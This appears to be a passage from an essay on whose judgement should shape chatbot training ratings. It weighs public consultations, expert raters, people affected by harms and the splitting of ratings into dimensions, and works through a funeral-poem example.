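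In one example in the Model Spec, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first asking the user to justify the business. A rater whose father died of lung cancer might prefer a reply that raises the ethical questions, but if her job is to apply OpenAI's judgement, she should mark that reply down. Written rules make that judgement easier to see and criticise, but they still leave a lot for whoever applies them to interpret. Coyne points out that when an AI model applies them, it takes its sense of words such as "harmful" from its training text, so the result mixes the designers' judgement with that of many unknown writers.

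Companies have also consulted the public. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of several questions on which people's values differ. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. Earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec, so this agreement is weaker evidence that the Spec itself reflects the participants' values. Most of the disagreements involved political content, sexual content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Staff turned these disagreements into proposals, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They didn't ask the participants whether the proposals reflected their views.

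*Widening the conversation on frontier AI* reports that Anthropic has sought advice from scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. One participant told Scientific American that everybody at the meeting was keen to listen, but that there was also a question of what to do with the information. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to talk to Claude users in 159 countries. Participants had chosen to use Claude and to be interviewed, so their hopes may differ from those of people who avoid AI.

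In all these consultations, the company decides what to do with the answers, which provide evidence about what people want but don't give anyone authority over the system. A company that describes its system as shaped by the public may therefore be claiming too much. Coyne warns that this can shift blame as well as credit, because if the system causes harm, the public seems partly responsible for decisions that the company made. Real authority would require a company to accept an answer it dislikes. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore calls for a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast frontier AI should develop. That is a much larger decision than how to rate chatbot replies, but such an assembly would have the independence that the companies' consultations lack.

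### Where experience should count

The case for experienced raters is strongest when newcomers can't tell whether an answer is wrong. Kazeev and Phan argue that raters who don't know a subject judge by fluency, confidence, length and surface plausibility. A system trained on their ratings learns to sound competent. Suppose a tenant asks whether her landlord can keep her deposit, and one reply confidently cites a law that parliament repealed ten years ago. Most people would find it convincing. A housing lawyer would reject it at once, however many other people preferred it.

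Something similar holds for craft. An experienced bricklayer can tell that a wall will crack, and an experienced editor can tell that readers will get lost on page three. Others could check both predictions. The case for favouring experts' ratings weakens as checking gets harder. When trained and general readers favoured opposite sides in comparisons of human and AI fiction, nobody could settle the disagreement by checking a prediction of this kind.

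Experts can also be wrong about what the person asking needs. The housing lawyer may prefer a reply that covers every exception, while the tenant needs to know what to write to her landlord tonight. A developer could ask the lawyer whether the advice is correct and ask tenants whether they could follow it.

### Why knowing more does not put someone in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund grants that some people know better than others what ought to be done, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. Someone can always reply, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Estlund calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a dietitian knows better than her neighbours what they should eat, but she has no right to control what they eat.

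In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill proposed giving educated people extra votes. Estlund is willing to assume that education makes people better voters, but he objects that educated people also tend to share a class and a background, and that their shared biases could do more harm than their education does good. Nobody could simply correct for these biases, because some of them will not have been noticed yet.

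Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce of expert raters made up of laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees. They may be excellent judges of a legal argument, but they are also likely to share views about work, religion and manners with others who spent years at university. A chatbot trained on their ratings will carry those views to people who don't hold them. Hiring experts from more countries would help offset national habits, but it would do less to offset the habits that graduates everywhere share.

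Defenders of expert raters can reply that a chatbot has no authority over anyone. If poets teach it to prefer unrhymed verse, a user who likes rhyme can ask for rhyme. This is a good reply where users can easily change what they get. Recommending a poem requires no authority, so Estlund's question matters little there. But users can't override a refusal to discuss some subject, and may never learn that the chatbot left something out, so the reply is poor in those cases. Decisions about what a system will refuse to do for anyone therefore need more justification than the knowledge of the people making them.

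Estlund concludes that a procedure must be more than fair. A coin toss is fair, but nobody would accept it as a way to decide criminal trials. A jury's verdict binds people partly because juries do better than chance and partly because people with very different outlooks can accept the procedure. Coyne borrows the comparison to show how evidence and authority can work together. A random sample of the public would have neither advantage in choosing a drug dose, but it could have both in deciding whether a chatbot should help write political advertisements, provided its members had time to hear the arguments.

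### What people who bear a harm can notice

Standpoint theorists, such as the philosopher Sandra Harding, argue that people in a vulnerable position often know things that outsiders, including trained ones, tend to miss. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a short, friendly note to his ex-wife that mentions her new blue curtains. An expert on abusive language would find nothing wrong with the note, but a woman who has been stalked would see at once that he has been standing outside the house.

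Coyne draws a useful consequence from this. A company that wants to know what a community thinks needs a representative sample, but one that wants to find hidden harms needs a *diverse* group, in which small minorities are present whatever their share of the population. Suppose one adult in a hundred has had a certain experience. The chance that a random panel of twelve includes nobody who has had it is

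$$0.99^{12} \approx 0.89$$

Even a panel of a hundred would miss it 37% of the time. The company would have to look for such people deliberately.

People affected by a harm can still misjudge particular cases. Some women who have been stalked might see danger in an innocent note, and they may disagree with one another. They can also teach others much of what they know. Once one of them has explained why the curtains matter, the language expert can spot the next such request. If her only claim is that she knows more, the company needs her explanation more than her vote. But she is also the one who will suffer if the company gets it wrong, and explaining what she knows doesn't change that. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that when a text mainly affects a minority group, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that group. Those raters' better knowledge and greater stake both support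 the suggestion, but only their stake would still support it after everyone else had learned what to look for.

### A poem for a funeral

A woman asks a chatbot for a poem to read at her father's funeral. He drove a bus for forty years, went fishing on Sundays and told terrible jokes. The chatbot offers a rhyming poem that ends with him fishing in heaven, and an unrhymed one that jokes that he is finally late after forty years of running on time.

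Asking raters which poem is better would combine several questions that different people are able to answer.

| Question | Who can best answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the poem get his life right? | The daughter |
| Can someone in tears read it aloud without stumbling? | Poets, and people who have led many funerals |
| Should it rhyme, and should it be funny? | The daughter |
| Would the joke offend the other mourners? | People from the same community |
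| Would the chatbot write it if he had died planting a bomb and she wanted to praise him for that? | Nobody by expertise alone |

Answering the second question takes knowledge of the craft. A celebrant who has watched hundreds of people try to read through tears knows that long sentences are risky and that two minutes is long enough. A poet would notice where the stress falls on the wrong word. These judgements are evidence, and a developer could check them by having people read the poems aloud.

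The third belongs to the daughter. A contractor who rates the two poems in advance has to imagine her. If he chooses the unrhymed one because he likes unrhymed poems, the company has recorded his taste instead of hers. Coyne says that questions of style mostly belong to the designers, because a company has a legitimate interest in how its product talks. That is reasonable for the chatbot's own sentences, such as its condolences. But the daughter will speak the poem to her family in her own voice, and the company has no comparable interest in how she talks. None of the three jobs covers her, because she isn't a rater. The Model Spec handles this better, since it treats tone as a default that users can change. The chatbot could also ask her whether her father would have liked the joke.

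A poll of the whole country would be a poor guide to whether the joke would offend, because people expect to laugh at some funerals and would be shocked by a pun about death at others. The developer needs evidence about the views of a particular community. Even with a good estimate, the system should present it to the daughter as a warning, since she knows her relatives.

The bomber is a harder case. Some people would say that any daughter may mourn her father as she likes, and others that a company shouldn't produce praise for political murder. A poet's skill doesn't help here, and the daughter's wishes can't settle the question because such a tribute may hurt the victims' families and encourage imitators. Coyne's idea of authority fits best here. The company could decide for itself and take responsibility, or let a representative group decide and follow the result.

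### Splitting the rating, and who decides on the split

Coyne recommends that developers divide ratings into separate dimensions and give each its own raters, instructions and method of combining answers. Anthropic had done a small part of this by 2022. Bai and colleagues collected helpfulness and harmfulness data separately, although they used crowdworkers for both.

Putting several questions on one form isn't enough to get separate judgments. In Prolific's comparisons of chatbots, people's answers to separate questions mostly followed how much they liked a model overall. A rater who loves the rhymed poem will probably also rate it easier to read. Having celebrants judge only readability and mourners judge only whether a poem suits them would avoid some of this, but it would mean hiring and managing more groups.

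The developer then has to put the answers back together. Suppose craft judges give the unrhymed poem 8 out of 10 and the rhymed one 5, while the daughter gives them 4 and 9. If craft counts for 60% of the total, the rhymed poem wins:

$$0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 9 = 6.6 \quad\text{against}\quad 0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 4 = 6.4$$

If craft counts for 70%, it loses by 6.2 to 6.8. Coyne accepts that someone must choose the weights, and suggests applying the same three models to that choice. But people may also disagree about which model should govern the weights, so this could go on forever. Here the developer can avoid weights by setting a minimum standard of craft and letting the daughter pick from all the poems that are accurate and readable. Someone still has to set the minimum, but people are more likely to agree that a poem is unreadable than on how many points of craft a point of comfort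 is worth.

More fundamentally, people disagree about which dimension a question belongs to, and the classification often decides whose view wins. A poet may consider "fishing in heaven" a cliché and therefore a fault of craft. The daughter may like it because everybody in the room will know it, and regard this as a matter of taste. If the developer classifies clichés as a matter of craft, the poet's view prevails before anyone has rated a poem. Raters may also disagree about whether the line is true, since a devout rater may believe it and an atheist may think it false but kind.

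Coyne discusses whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but leaves the decision to the public because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Kazeev and Phan would not let any vote override accuracy, so the chatbot might decline to answer but could never name the wrong winner. The two positions are closer than they seem if the public decides only whether the chatbot answers and the evidence determines what it says. They still differ on whether a majority may keep a chatbot silent about an established fact. There is a strong case that it may not, because the people who voted for silence may be the ones who most need the fact.

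Calling a question factual does not always remove the disagreement. Kazeev and Phan want to judge advice by its results, but they note that one could score advice about education on later earnings, independence or its effect on civic life. They say the choice should depend on the user's goals. Where people disagree about the goal, Kazeev and Phan treat the dispute as a legitimate conflict of values.

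A developer can at least find out when the classification matters. If poets and mourners prefer the same poem, nobody needs to settle whether a cliché is a fault of craft. If they disagree, the chatbot can offer both poems and let each user choose. Offering a choice doesn't work for the bomber's tribute, because the daughter would choose and the victims' families would have no say. In such cases, a company should publish who decided and why, so that people who think it asked the wrong group can object to something specific.
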